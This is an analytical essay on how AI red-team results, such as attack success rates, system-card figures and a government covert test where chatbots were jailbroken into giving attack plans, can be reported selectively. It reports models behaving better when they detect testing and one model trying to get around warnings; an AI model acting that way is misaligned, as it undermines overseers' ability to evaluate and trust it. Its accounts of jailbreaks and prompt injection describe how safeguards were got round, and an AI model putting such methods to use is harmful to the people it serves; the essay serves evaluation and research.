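# Selective reporting in AI red-teaming, and what outcome-reporting reforms offer

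## What a red-team result is and how it can be reported selectively

AI red-teaming means trying to make an AI system behave harmfully or break its own rules, in order to find or measure its weaknesses. AI companies, government institutes, hired specialists, academics and hobbyists all do it. A tester might ask a chatbot for help with a weapon, or plant instructions in a web page to see whether an AI agent (a model that can take actions) obeys them. The results appear in research papers, company announcements, social media posts and system cards, which are developers' reports on their tests of a model, usually published at its release.

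Red-team reports often cover only part of what the testers did. Selective reporting means publishing only some of what was tested or measured, and choosing that part based on the results. A selective report can consist entirely of true statements. Someone who reads three transcripts of successful attacks cannot tell whether the testers made four attempts or four thousand. Medicine has the same problem with clinical trials and has been trying to fix it for longer.

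### The parts of a test

A red-team test targets a specific version of a model, which the product name alone doesn't identify. OpenAI has brought in outside testers for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. Staff choose testers to suit their open questions about the model, decide which version they will get, write instructions and supply an interface, then sort the findings and turn some of them into repeatable tests. The version may be an early snapshot with no safety measures, a later one with some or most of them, or the released product. Testing the early snapshot shows developers the model's underlying risks, but not how safe the finished product is.

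A red-team result also depends on the model's settings. For its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning settings, where most usage happens, and capability at the highest. Both choices are defensible, but the resulting safety and capability scores apply to different configurations of the model.

A goal is one harmful thing the tester tries to obtain. An attempt is one try at a goal, ending in one response that someone scores. Testers usually make many attempts at each goal, and often each attempt builds on the last: the tester reads a refusal, rewords the request and goes again. Such a series is a campaign, and it counts statistically as one trial, because its attempts are not independent. (OpenAI's staff use "campaign" more loosely, for a whole testing project.)

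Testers also work from instructions, which readers seldom see. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that the instructions differ along thirteen dimensions, including their length and whether they define harm. The researchers then gave one automated attacker 45 versions of the instructions and ran it against five models, collecting 20,812 usable responses. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% of the time when they did not. The templates with examples also differed in other ways, so the examples may not explain the whole gap. Still, the researchers' conclusion that nobody can interpret a success rate without its instructions seems only slightly too strong.

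The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The stopping point may be a fixed number of attempts, a deadline, a budget or the first success. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises exercises that end as soon as harmful content appears, because they don't test whether a user could use it.

The published statement comes last and is the only part most outsiders see. Ahmad and colleagues treat disclosure as a choice, and they list what a developer "might choose to disclose": the versions, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples.

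### Finding a failure and counting failures

People red-team for two purposes, and each needs its own kind of report.

One purpose of red-teaming is to show that a failure is possible. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this an "existence proof", and it takes only one successful attack. To check the result, a reader needs to know the exact version tested, what the tester asked for, what the system returned and whether anyone could reproduce it. Failed attempts help show how much effort the attack takes, but they don't invalidate a successful one.

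The other purpose is to measure how often failures happen. For this, the reader needs the denominator, which is everything that could have counted as a success, including all the attempts, goals, campaigns, test sets and model versions. The reader also needs to know how the testers chose the goals, how many tries they allowed and how often the judge errs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, stresses that a harm rate depends on the procedure, the scoring rule, the kind of attacker the testers assume and the sampling, as well as the model. A change in any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

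Much confusion comes from treating a few alarming transcripts as proof that a model fails often, or a low failure rate as proof that a determined attacker will not succeed.

Red-teaming began more as a search for examples. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises, five run by AI companies and one at the DEF CON hacker conference, and surveyed 104 papers. It found little common practice. Some organisations ran one round of testing, while others kept returning to the risks they had found. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the companies described six or seven months of testing before release. Crowdworkers who were short of time kept returning to the risk that was easiest to trigger, so harder ones may have gone untested.

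Reporting was just as uneven. The organisers published examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, and released the full set of 38,961 attacks in only one of those. Testers found problems in every exercise, but no exercise led to a decision against release, and outsiders often could not tell whether the developer had dealt with the problems. Because no reporting standard existed, the researchers proposed a bank of questions for red teams to answer before, during and after a test.

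Red-team results became numerical partly through automation. For DALL-E 3, according to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI took prompts that human testers had written, had GPT-4 generate more like them, and used a classifier to check how the system handled each one. This turned a set of examples into a test that staff could rerun and score. Of the 228 works in the 2026 review by Feffer and colleagues, 190 describe automated methods. Chouldechova and colleagues find that researchers now routinely use attack success rates (ASRs), the share of goals or attempts that the judge scores as successes, to rank both models and attacks. Microsoft, whose red team has tested more than 100 products, still treats red-teaming in the older way, as a search for weaknesses in whole systems, and distinguishes it from safety benchmarking.

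### Five kinds of selection

In this invented example, a company sells two versions of a model, A and B, and its testers keep the log below. In the chat test, they try to get harmful answers. In the agent test, they try to get a model with access to email and files to take harmful actions. They make ten attempts at each goal.

| Version | Test | Goals | Attempts | Successful attempts | Goals reached |
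|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Chat | 20 | 200 | 12 | 6 |
| A | Agent | 10 | 100 | 20 | 7 |
| B | Chat | 20 | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| B | Agent | 10 | 100 | 9 | 5 |

The simplest kind of selective reporting is to leave out some of the attempts. A critic could publish three of the twelve successful transcripts from A's chat test and omit the 188 failures. The company could do the reverse with B's chat test by dropping the two goals that the testers reached, perhaps on the ground that they were badly worded. It could then report a clean result, meaning that no attack succeeded, from the remaining 180 attempts.

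Selection among measures means choosing which result to report from the same set of attempts. In A's chat test, 6% of attempts succeeded, but the testers reached 30% of their goals. Both figures are correct, but an author who looks at both and then reports only the more convenient one has reported selectively. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how far apart such measures can be, in its results for attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. On OpenAI's internal test, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks, averaged over single queries. On an outside firm's test, attackers with 15 attempts per scenario had an estimated success rate of 8.5%. The two tests used different attacks, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI published both figures, but a company could publish only the 99.79% without saying anything false.

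The company might also select among whole tests, publishing the chat tests and withholding the agent tests. When this happens across a field, so that studies with welcome results are more likely to be published, it is called publication bias. The company can select among model versions in a similar way. It might report that 1% of attacks on "our model" succeed, which is true of B in the chat test, while 6% succeed on A, the version some customers bought.

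The remaining way to report selectively is through wording and emphasis. The company could publish the entire table and still open its announcement with "resists 99% of attacks", and put the agent tests in an appendix under "areas for further work". A rule requiring full disclosure would not prevent this, because the company would have disclosed everything.

These kinds of selective reporting are easy to combine. Over the whole log, 43 of 600 attempts succeeded, or about 7%, but an author can report a figure anywhere from 0% to 70% without making up data by choosing which test, version and measure to use.

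Reporting is selective only if the choice of what to report depends on the results. If the company had decided before testing to report only the chat tests, its report would be narrow but not selective. Dropping a test later can also be legitimate if the company explains why. In the Astra card, OpenAI announced that it had retired two older tests because recent models had "saturated" them, meaning they scored too near the maximum for the tests to separate one model from another. Two months earlier, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's flagship had scored 1.000 on one of these tests and 0.910 on the other, so the explanation fits the first better than the second. But because OpenAI gave a reason, readers can dispute it, which they couldn't do if the company had dropped the tests without comment.

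### Problems that look similar

Judge error puts wrong entries in the log, whatever anyone later publishes from it. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both truly fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Because the judge makes different mistakes on the two models, their measured success rates average 46% and 60%. Publishing every attempt would not remove that gap. (Trying several judges and keeping the kindest one, on the other hand, is selection among measures.)

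A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. According to OpenAI's summary in the GPT-5.6 card, the UK AI Security Institute saw signs of such awareness in 3.2% of runs in one evaluation and 9% in another. If a model behaves better during testing than in use, even a complete log will make it look safer than it is. In the simpler case of fabrication, the published number matches nothing in the log.

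Withholding that a developer openly declares is harder to classify. OpenAI states in the same card that its public account of the GPT-5.6 safeguards summarises an internal report and leaves out details that might help attackers. Readers know that something is missing and roughly why. This is not selective reporting if the reason really is security, but it starts to become selective if the developer only ever withholds bad results as too sensitive. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that policymakers and users should learn that jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its refusals) exist. That does not require publishing the method. A count of successes also gives an attacker very little.

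### When a lab fixes a flaw and reports only the retest

In a variant of this case, the company trains version A further against the attacks that worked, producing version B. It withdraws A and publishes only B's chat result. Has it reported selectively?

Arguably it has not. Customers use B, and Ahmad and colleagues note that findings from an early version may be obsolete once the developer updates the system. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI describes its routine for jailbreaks as "reproduce, mitigate and retest", and labs should retest after a fix.

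But a reader who sees only the retest lacks two facts. The first is whether the attacks were new. If the testers reran the attacks the company had just trained against, the 1% measures how well the fix covers known attacks, and new ones might succeed as often as before. OpenAI dealt with this in the Astra card by drawing half the prompts in each fixed set of jailbreak tests from an attacker model that it had kept out of training.

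The number of rounds is also missing. Suppose the fixes achieve nothing and each retest has a one-in-ten chance of coming out clean by luck. A lab that keeps patching and retesting until it gets a clean result then has about a 52% chance of getting one within seven rounds (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52).

So whether the company has reported selectively depends on how it words the result. "We found flaws, fixed them and ran one new round with new attacks, of which 1% succeeded" is brief but fair. Writing only "In our testing, 1% of attacks succeeded" is selective if the company left out the first test because of its result.

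### Who selects what

Outside researchers tend to report successful attacks, because breaking a model gets attention and failing to break one gets almost none. A failure may also mean only that the researcher lacked skill or time. Developers have products to sell and cannot credibly promise that no attack will ever work, so they tend to report favourable percentages, preferably ones that improve on their previous model's.

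The evidence for this pattern comes from individual cases, not a count of how often it occurs. SC Media reported that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the company cited benchmark results and about 5,000 hours of red-teaming, while at least three groups of researchers announced that they had jailbroken the model. Before the Astra release, OpenAI advertised that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI explains in the Astra card that attacker models had built its fixed jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to score lower. If the 91.5% figure comes from such prompts, part of the improvement is due to how OpenAI chose them.

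Accounts of a model's safety can conflict without anyone having hidden something. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful ones. A developer reporting on the biological requests and a critic posting toxic output could both be accurate.

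There are exceptions on both sides. OpenAI disclosed in the Astra card that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model tried to get around warnings in 19% of runs of one test. FAR.AI published its failures along with its successes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It attacked four leading models under identical conditions and reported that every attack on two of them had failed, with no universal jailbreak (one that works across many forbidden requests) below an estimated cost of $14,000.

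## Reporting a successful attack without the failed ones

A published success shows that a model can fail, but not whether the attack took one attempt or three hundred. The usual defence of leaving out failed attempts is that they hardly matter, because a real attacker also needs only one success.

### "The attacker needs only one"

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. An attacker whose attempt fails can try again at little cost.
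2. One success is enough to do harm.
3. If a tester found a working attack, a real attacker can find one too.
4. People are still using the version that the tester broke.

If all four premises are true, someone can use the model to do harm, however many attempts failed. But the failed attempts are often evidence for or against those premises.

Retrying is easy only if the developer allows it. An attack that takes 300 requests gives the developer 300 chances to notice and close the account, instead of one. Whether one success is enough depends on the harm. Nobody can take back workable weapon instructions, but one insulting answer does little damage, and the importance of such harms depends on how many users encounter them. The third premise depends on skill, since an expert's success after weeks of work shows little about what an amateur could do in an evening. The fourth can stop being true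 whenever the developer updates the model.

Even if we accept all four premises, we can conclude only that harm is possible. Suppose anyone can break one model in a minute, but a specialist needs a month to break another. Transcripts of the two successful attacks would look much the same. A reader who sees only a successful attack therefore can't tell how likely the failure is, how much effort it takes to produce, whether other models share it, or which model is worse.

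### The GAO tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, secretly tested whether a malicious person could use AI platforms to plan an attack. It tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most-used platforms as of April 2026. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released on 18 November, describes two scenarios chosen after discussions with experts: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and tested each platform once. It labelled the results A to D and did not reveal which company each letter stood for.

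Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, describes more of the procedure from the full report. The investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prewritten prompts from a federal standards agency, a research organisation and academic studies, but these failed on all four platforms. Then they improvised, fitting each request to the previous answers. They had decided to stop testing a platform as soon as it gave them something that looked workable, or after 24 working hours if it had not.

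Every platform produced such information in under 12 hours. GAO checked it through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and counted it as viable if a person could probably carry out a plan based on it. According to Brinsa, GAO acknowledged that it could not verify every step.

Many of GAO's attempts failed. GAO reports that its prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms, including refusals, removed content and suspended accounts, and that investigators got around them with common techniques. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Kevin Walsh of GAO says one company found that, of more than 300 of the agency's prompts, roughly a third got benign answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected to something less harmful. According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three fell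 short of its current policy.

By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT failed in less than 1% of its responses, but counted by campaign it failed in one out of one. The campaign count fits GAO's question better, because someone planning an attack wants a usable plan and can tolerate any number of refusals first. The response count is still informative, because hundreds of exchanges gave the developer a long time to notice what was happening. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that one platform locked GAO's account, but only after providing the information.

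### What the GAO results support

GAO ran four campaigns and reported all four, which makes its evidence stronger than a transcript from someone who may have tried fifty times. All four succeeded. Suppose a campaign like GAO's had the same chance of succeeding on every platform. If that chance were below about 47%, four successes out of four would happen less than 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). So it seems likely that such campaigns often worked on these products in spring 2026.

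The calculation assumes that the four campaigns were independent, but GAO ran them all and may have applied what it learned from one to the next. We can also infer little from it about any single platform. If only one in five such campaigns worked on Gemini, GAO would still have had a 20% chance of succeeding in its only try. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the coverage, notes that GAO described its sample as not statistically significant.

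The 12-hour figure gives some idea of the effort these investigators needed, but GAO warns that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The investigators were also only posing as novices. An actual novice who copied published prompts would presumably have got stuck where the investigators first did, and GAO did not test how many novices could get past that point by improvising.

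Nobody can rank the four companies from these results. Random assignment kept the investigators from giving each chatbot the scenario on which it looked weakest, but they tested each platform only once. If a bombing test had failed and a grid test had succeeded, nobody could have said whether the platform or the scenario made the difference. In fact, all four tests succeeded, and the published results don't identify the companies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, nevertheless disputed the comparison between models, FedScoop reports.

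It is also unclear how much the chatbots added to what an attacker could already do. GAO acknowledges on its web page for the report that the information wasn't new, and says the danger is that the platforms assembled viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". To measure that gain, GAO would have needed a second group doing the same task with a search engine. According to Raw Story, the companies objected that the test had no such control group. This seems to be their best objection, but it does not affect the finding that the safeguards failed.

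*Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) quotes GAO's conclusion that misuse of the technology "represents a growing risk to national and economic security". One round of tests can't show that the risk is growing, though it may well be, because there is no earlier round to compare it with. In a GAO video interview quoted by FedScoop, Walsh made the narrower claim that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them", which a single verified success is enough to support.

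### How the press worded it

The coverage differs mainly in how much of the chatbots' resistance appears in the headline or opening lines. The headline of CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) continues with "when asked to", which is misleading because the platforms refused when investigators simply asked. Mascaro's report for the Associated Press opens with "when prompted by investigators", which is accurate but also omits the refusals. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) at least shows that there were safeguards to overcome.

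Other outlets wrote that the safeguards had failed. The summary line of *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) says that guardrails "failed to prevent" the plans. This is correct if each campaign is counted as a whole, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the guardrails did nothing, which is wrong for most individual responses. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) has a headline that claims only a possibility, and its summary line mentions the bypassed safeguards.

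GAO also reported selectively in the "Fast Facts" at the top of its web page. It wrote there that its prompts "produced verified, feasible attacks" and left the refusals for the longer summary underneath. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the study, said in a response quoted by FedScoop that a terrorist could log on and leave with a "concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours. The tests support that claim for the spring versions and a user as capable as GAO's investigators, but readers couldn't tell from the quotation that those conditions applied.

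### What a denominator adds

A few months earlier, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, had tested chatbots on similar subjects and reported how often they helped. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025 on 18 scenarios involving planned violence. The chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of all responses analysed and discouraged violence in 12%.

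These figures support conclusions that GAO's do not. The chatbots usually helped in this test, so a few unlucky transcripts cannot explain the result. Readers can also compare products. Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI mostly refused. Claude discouraged violence 76% of the time, against an average of 12% for all ten chatbots. If each chatbot counted equally towards that average, the other nine averaged about 5% ((10 × 12 − 76) / 9 ≈ 4.9).

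A fixed set of scenarios also lets others check later claims of improvement. Google and OpenAI told CNN that they had introduced new models since the study. Anyone with the study's questions and scoring rules could test the new models and see whether the rates had fallen.

But the testers still chose the 18 scenarios, the age of the invented users and the definition of "actionable assistance". The definition matters a lot because the answers ranged from campus maps, which ChatGPT offered in a conversation about school violence, to open encouragement from Character.AI. The headline finding that eight of the ten chatbots were "willing" to help also depends on a cut-off, since a chatbot can refuse most requests and still help with some. The 75% rate applies to these scenarios and rules, and doesn't estimate how often chatbots help real teenagers plan violence, because the researchers did not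 sample real conversations.

A low attack success rate also doesn't mean that a persistent attacker will fail. Claude mostly refused in the CCDH test, yet a few months later GAO obtained attack information from it and three other platforms. The two results are compatible because the tests used different scenarios and methods, and probably different model versions. How quickly a small chance of success adds up over repeated attempts has to be calculated separately.

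### Do denominators give developers an excuse?

It is reasonable to worry that if critics must report every failed attempt, developers can use the failures to make a real flaw look negligible. When Walsh described the company's breakdown of GAO's prompts into thirds, he added, "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" OpenAI's three responses in 325 could serve the same purpose in a press release.

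Such a rate depends on how the tester conducts the conversation. A tester who adds harmless questions will lower the rate without making the model any safer, and about a third of the answers in the company's breakdown were benign. And if a developer claims that its safeguards stop people from obtaining attack plans, one campaign that obtained a plan refutes the claim, however low the rate.

Critics need to report how many attempts they made only when they claim how often a model fails or which model is worse. A critic who claims only that a failure is possible can even withhold the details from the public, as long as the developer gets enough to reproduce it. GAO withheld its prompts from the public but shared its findings with the companies on request, according to ABC News. When a total is needed, the critic only has to count the attempts already made, not run hundreds more. A developer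 whose own service handled the attack can usually count the attempts itself, as OpenAI did, so it has little excuse for setting a report aside because the critic gave no total.

### When one success is enough to act on

A developer should fix a flaw if the expected harm from leaving it alone exceeds the cost of the fix. The expected harm is the chance that a real attacker repeats the success before the flaw is closed, multiplied by the harm that would result. The failed attempts help to estimate that chance. But if an attack could cause many deaths and the fix takes a week of engineering, the fix is justified even when the chance is tiny, and waiting for a better estimate only gives attackers more time.

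A developer should therefore act at once on a success reported without the failed attempts if the potential harm is severe and someone has reproduced the attack on a version that people can use. The case for acting is even stronger if the method is common or already circulating. The developer should fix the vulnerability, search its logs for other users who succeeded with the same method, and check whether related attacks still work. If the harm is mild, or the fix would make the model refuse many legitimate requests, it makes sense to measure how often the attack succeeds first.

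By this standard, GAO's findings warranted immediate work on the spring versions. By November the products had changed, and all four companies said they had improved their safeguards. Anthropic also told GAO that it designs on the assumption that "any single protection can be defeated", so Congress would learn little from another isolated success. Hassan plans hearings on AI safety for early 2027, and the senators could learn more from a rerun of GAO's campaigns on the current versions, with several tests per platform and both scenarios tried on every platform.

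## How one set of attempts yields many attack success rates

A model's attack success rate depends on choices that even a complete log of attempts doesn't settle: whether to count attempts or goals, how many tries to allow at each goal, which judge to use and which safeguards to leave on. Each combination of choices gives a different rate, and all of the rates can be correct.

The published prompt-injection results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, give an idea of the range. In prompt injection, an attacker slips in instructions that override the ones a model should follow. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports two results from OpenAI's own tests. Anthropic ran Sol as a comparison in the Claude Opus 5 system card, and OpenAI used it as the baseline in the Astra card. Both comparisons used attacks from competitions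 run by the security firm Gray Swan.

| Source | Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol | Tries allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechRepublic | OpenAI's test, typed into the chat | 1 | about 0.05% |
| TechRepublic | OpenAI's test, hidden in outside content | 1 | 3.77% |
| Anthropic | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 1 | 3.1% |
| Anthropic | Gray Swan, the same 1,130 attacks | 15 | 20.0% |
| OpenAI | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 27.0% |

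The highest rate is 540 times the lowest. Much of that spread comes from different attacks, but Anthropic's two figures come from one set of attacks on one model and differ only in the number of tries.

### From one try to many

Suppose each try at a goal succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the other tries turn out. Then k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.5% and 50 tries, it is about 22%.

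That calculation is for one goal. When a test covers many goals, the answer also depends on how the model's weakness is distributed among them. Suppose a test makes 50 attempts at each of 200 goals, and 0.5% of the 10,000 attempts succeed. The success rate could be 0.5% for every goal, or it could be 10% for ten goals and zero for the other 190.

| | All 200 goals equally weak | Ten weak goals |
|---|---|---|
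| Chance of success per attempt | 0.5% at every goal | 10% at ten goals, 0% at the rest |
| Expected successes in 10,000 attempts | 50 | 50 |
| Goals reached within 50 tries | 44 (22%) | 10 (5%) |
| Goals reached within 200 tries | 127 (63%) | 10 (5%) |

Both developers could truthfully publish "0.5%", even though one has ten specific problems to fix and the other has a model that an attacker can get to do most things by trying repeatedly.

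A given number of successes reaches the most goals when it is spread evenly across them, because a second success at the same goal adds nothing to the count of goals reached. Putting a model's average success rate per attempt into the formula therefore gives an upper bound on the share of goals reached, at least when the attempts are independent.

Anthropic's results for Opus 5 show that the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeds can be far below the ceiling for a real model. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario, against the model without added safeguards. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts on coding tasks and 0.54% on tasks where the model operated a computer through its screen. If every scenario had been equally weak, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about two thirds of them in each test. It actually did so in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios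 and one of the 14 computer scenarios. The success rate per scenario was therefore over four times as high for coding, even though the rates per attempt were nearly the same.

Extrapolating also gets riskier as k grows. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in one Gray Swan test, attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the model were equally vulnerable in every case, the formula would give 38% for ten attempts, close to the measured rate, but 99% for 100, far above it.

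The formula can also err in the other direction, because real attackers learn, as GAO's investigators did after their prewritten prompts failed. The success rate of isolated prompts is very weak evidence of how often such a campaign would succeed, so the tester has to run whole campaigns and count the successful ones.

### Best of 392 against a single try

Researchers who invent attacks want high success rates, and allowing more tries is an easy way to get them. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study in which Huang and colleagues compared their new jailbreak with an established one on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The new jailbreak had a success rate of 0.89, and the established one had a rate of 0.31.

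For the new method, Huang's team collected 392 responses to each harmful request, used a scoring program to pick the most promising one, and had a judge decide whether it succeeded. For the old method, they generated one response per request. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98). The new method may still be better, but comparing these two success rates doesn't show that. A fairer test would have used 392 tries for both methods.

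Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment, drawing 49 responses to each request at each of the 49 model settings that Huang's team had used, and at some settings with more randomness. The success rate for a single try stayed at around 0.2, except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as randomness increased. Added randomness made many of the weak requests less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance to others that had had almost none. This moves the results towards the "equally weak" column in the table above, which raises the best-of-49 rate even if the average doesn't change.

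A separate rerun used no jailbreak. It took 160 plain requests from a study of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one 50 times to a small Llama 2 model at a very random setting. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The original study had reported 88% for its best jailbreak on this model and less than 60% for most of the others. Those jailbreaks had about 50 tries per request, while the plain requests used as a baseline had one try each and scored 31%. The rerun used a slightly different judge, so I wouldn't draw conclusions from the gap between 83% and 88%. But anyone who proposes a new jailbreak and reports its best-of-50 rate should first show that it beats sending the plain request 50 times.

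Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. Comparing best-of-392 with a single try fails this condition, much as a medical trial would if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate must measure the quantity it is supposed to. Many of the 160 requests fail this condition because a model could properly answer them, so a high "attack success rate" on them may show only that the model is useful. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues think only one clearly breaks OpenAI's policy.

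### What the judge gets wrong

Let α be the share of responses that really are harmful. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless ones it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then, on average:

ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

This explains how one judge could score two equally unsafe models at 46% and 60% in the example by Chouldechova and colleagues. With α at 0.5, the judge would produce those scores if it had a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on one model, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the other. Judges also err unevenly across models in practice. The developers of one jailbreak noticed that their judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models.

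False positives matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose 0.5% of responses are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The measured rate is about 1.4%, nearly three times the true one, and about two thirds of the measured successes are mistakes. Allowing many tries makes this worse. If the judge's mistakes were independent, a model that never gave a harmful response would appear to fail on 98% of goals after 392 tries at each.

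A tester who knows both error rates can correct for them by rearranging the formula to α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). But the tester has to measure the error rates separately for each model, and few jailbreak studies do.

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured how much the choice of judge matters in Garak, a popular program that attacks models automatically and scores the results. They gave the same responses from three models to Garak's own judges, most of which look for fixed words or patterns, and to an AI judge. The judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of them. When the researchers checked those 22 categories with a separate AI verifier, it agreed with Garak's judges 72% of the time and with the AI judge 89% of the time. (The verifier in turn matched a human's labels on 93% of 200 responses,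 though the human was the paper's first author.)

Erez and colleagues also write that success rates can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. They calculated this margin, which is in percentage points, rather than observing a change of that size. It equals the share of responses on which the AI judge and the verifier disagreed, applied on both sides of the measured rate. If two judges disagree on 33% of responses, their success rates can differ by at most 33 points, and they differ by less if some of the disagreements go in opposite directions.

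### Anthropic's prompt-injection rates

On the Gray Swan test, Anthropic reports that an attacker succeeds 0.2% of the time with one attempt against Opus 5, and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the rates are 0.5% and 5.5%. Anthropic writes that attackers are ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. That is correct for 15 attempts, but with one attempt they are about 15 times as likely to succeed, so here Anthropic chose the comparison less favorable to Opus 5.

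Anthropic also points out that one attempt on Sol succeeds more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Like Huang's team, Anthropic compares a single attempt with many, but its argument is sound because Opus 5 does better even though attackers get more attempts on it. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and its competitors' models as the public gets them, possibly with some, which should, if anything, have helped the competitors.

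Adding Astra to this ranking would be a mistake. OpenAI reports a rate of 8.5% for Astra within 15 attempts, but it tested Astra with safeguards enabled and on the larger set of 1,810 attacks, where Sol's rate was 27.0% rather than 20.0%. The two cards don't give enough information to tell how Astra would do on Anthropic's version of the test.

Counting attempts and counting scenarios can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a safeguard works. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports attacks on the older Sonnet 4.6 as it operated a computer, with and without safeguards. With safeguards, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 12.0% to 6.21%, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded rose from 6 of 14 to 9 of 14. With so few scenarios, the rise may be due to chance. Still, a company that published only the attempt rate could say that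 its safeguards had nearly halved attack success, while a critic who had only the scenario counts could say that the safeguards had made things worse.

Results for the same model also vary between settings. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed, while in a graphical interface the attack success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards.

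The most quotable number in the Opus 5 card is a zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the model's browser agents succeeded in 129 scenarios. That is correct for "auto mode", Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, with ten attempts per scenario. Without safeguards, attackers broke 11 of the 129 scenarios when the model used extended reasoning and 15 when it didn't. Nor was the zero new. Anthropic had already reported it for Sonnet 5 and for Claude Mythos 5, and attackers had broken 71 scenarios on Mythos 5 without safeguards. So the safeguards probably deserve much of the credit that the headline gives to Opus 5. (How much anyone can conclude from a zero is a separate problem.)

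The card's browser results include no attack success rate for Anthropic's Cowork product without auto mode. Anthropic explains that Cowork runs with some safeguards even then, but that it left these out of the test to compare the bare model with the safest setup. Someone who uses Cowork without auto mode gets a level of protection somewhere between the two.

### OpenAI's 91.5% against 59%

When OpenAI announced these refusal rates for Astra and Sol, it didn't say how many requests it used, how many times it tried each one, or which judge scored the responses. With 200 requests, the margin of error on the 91.5% would be about four points, and with 2,000 it would be just over one. Both margins are small compared with the 32.5-point improvement, so the missing number of requests is not the main problem.

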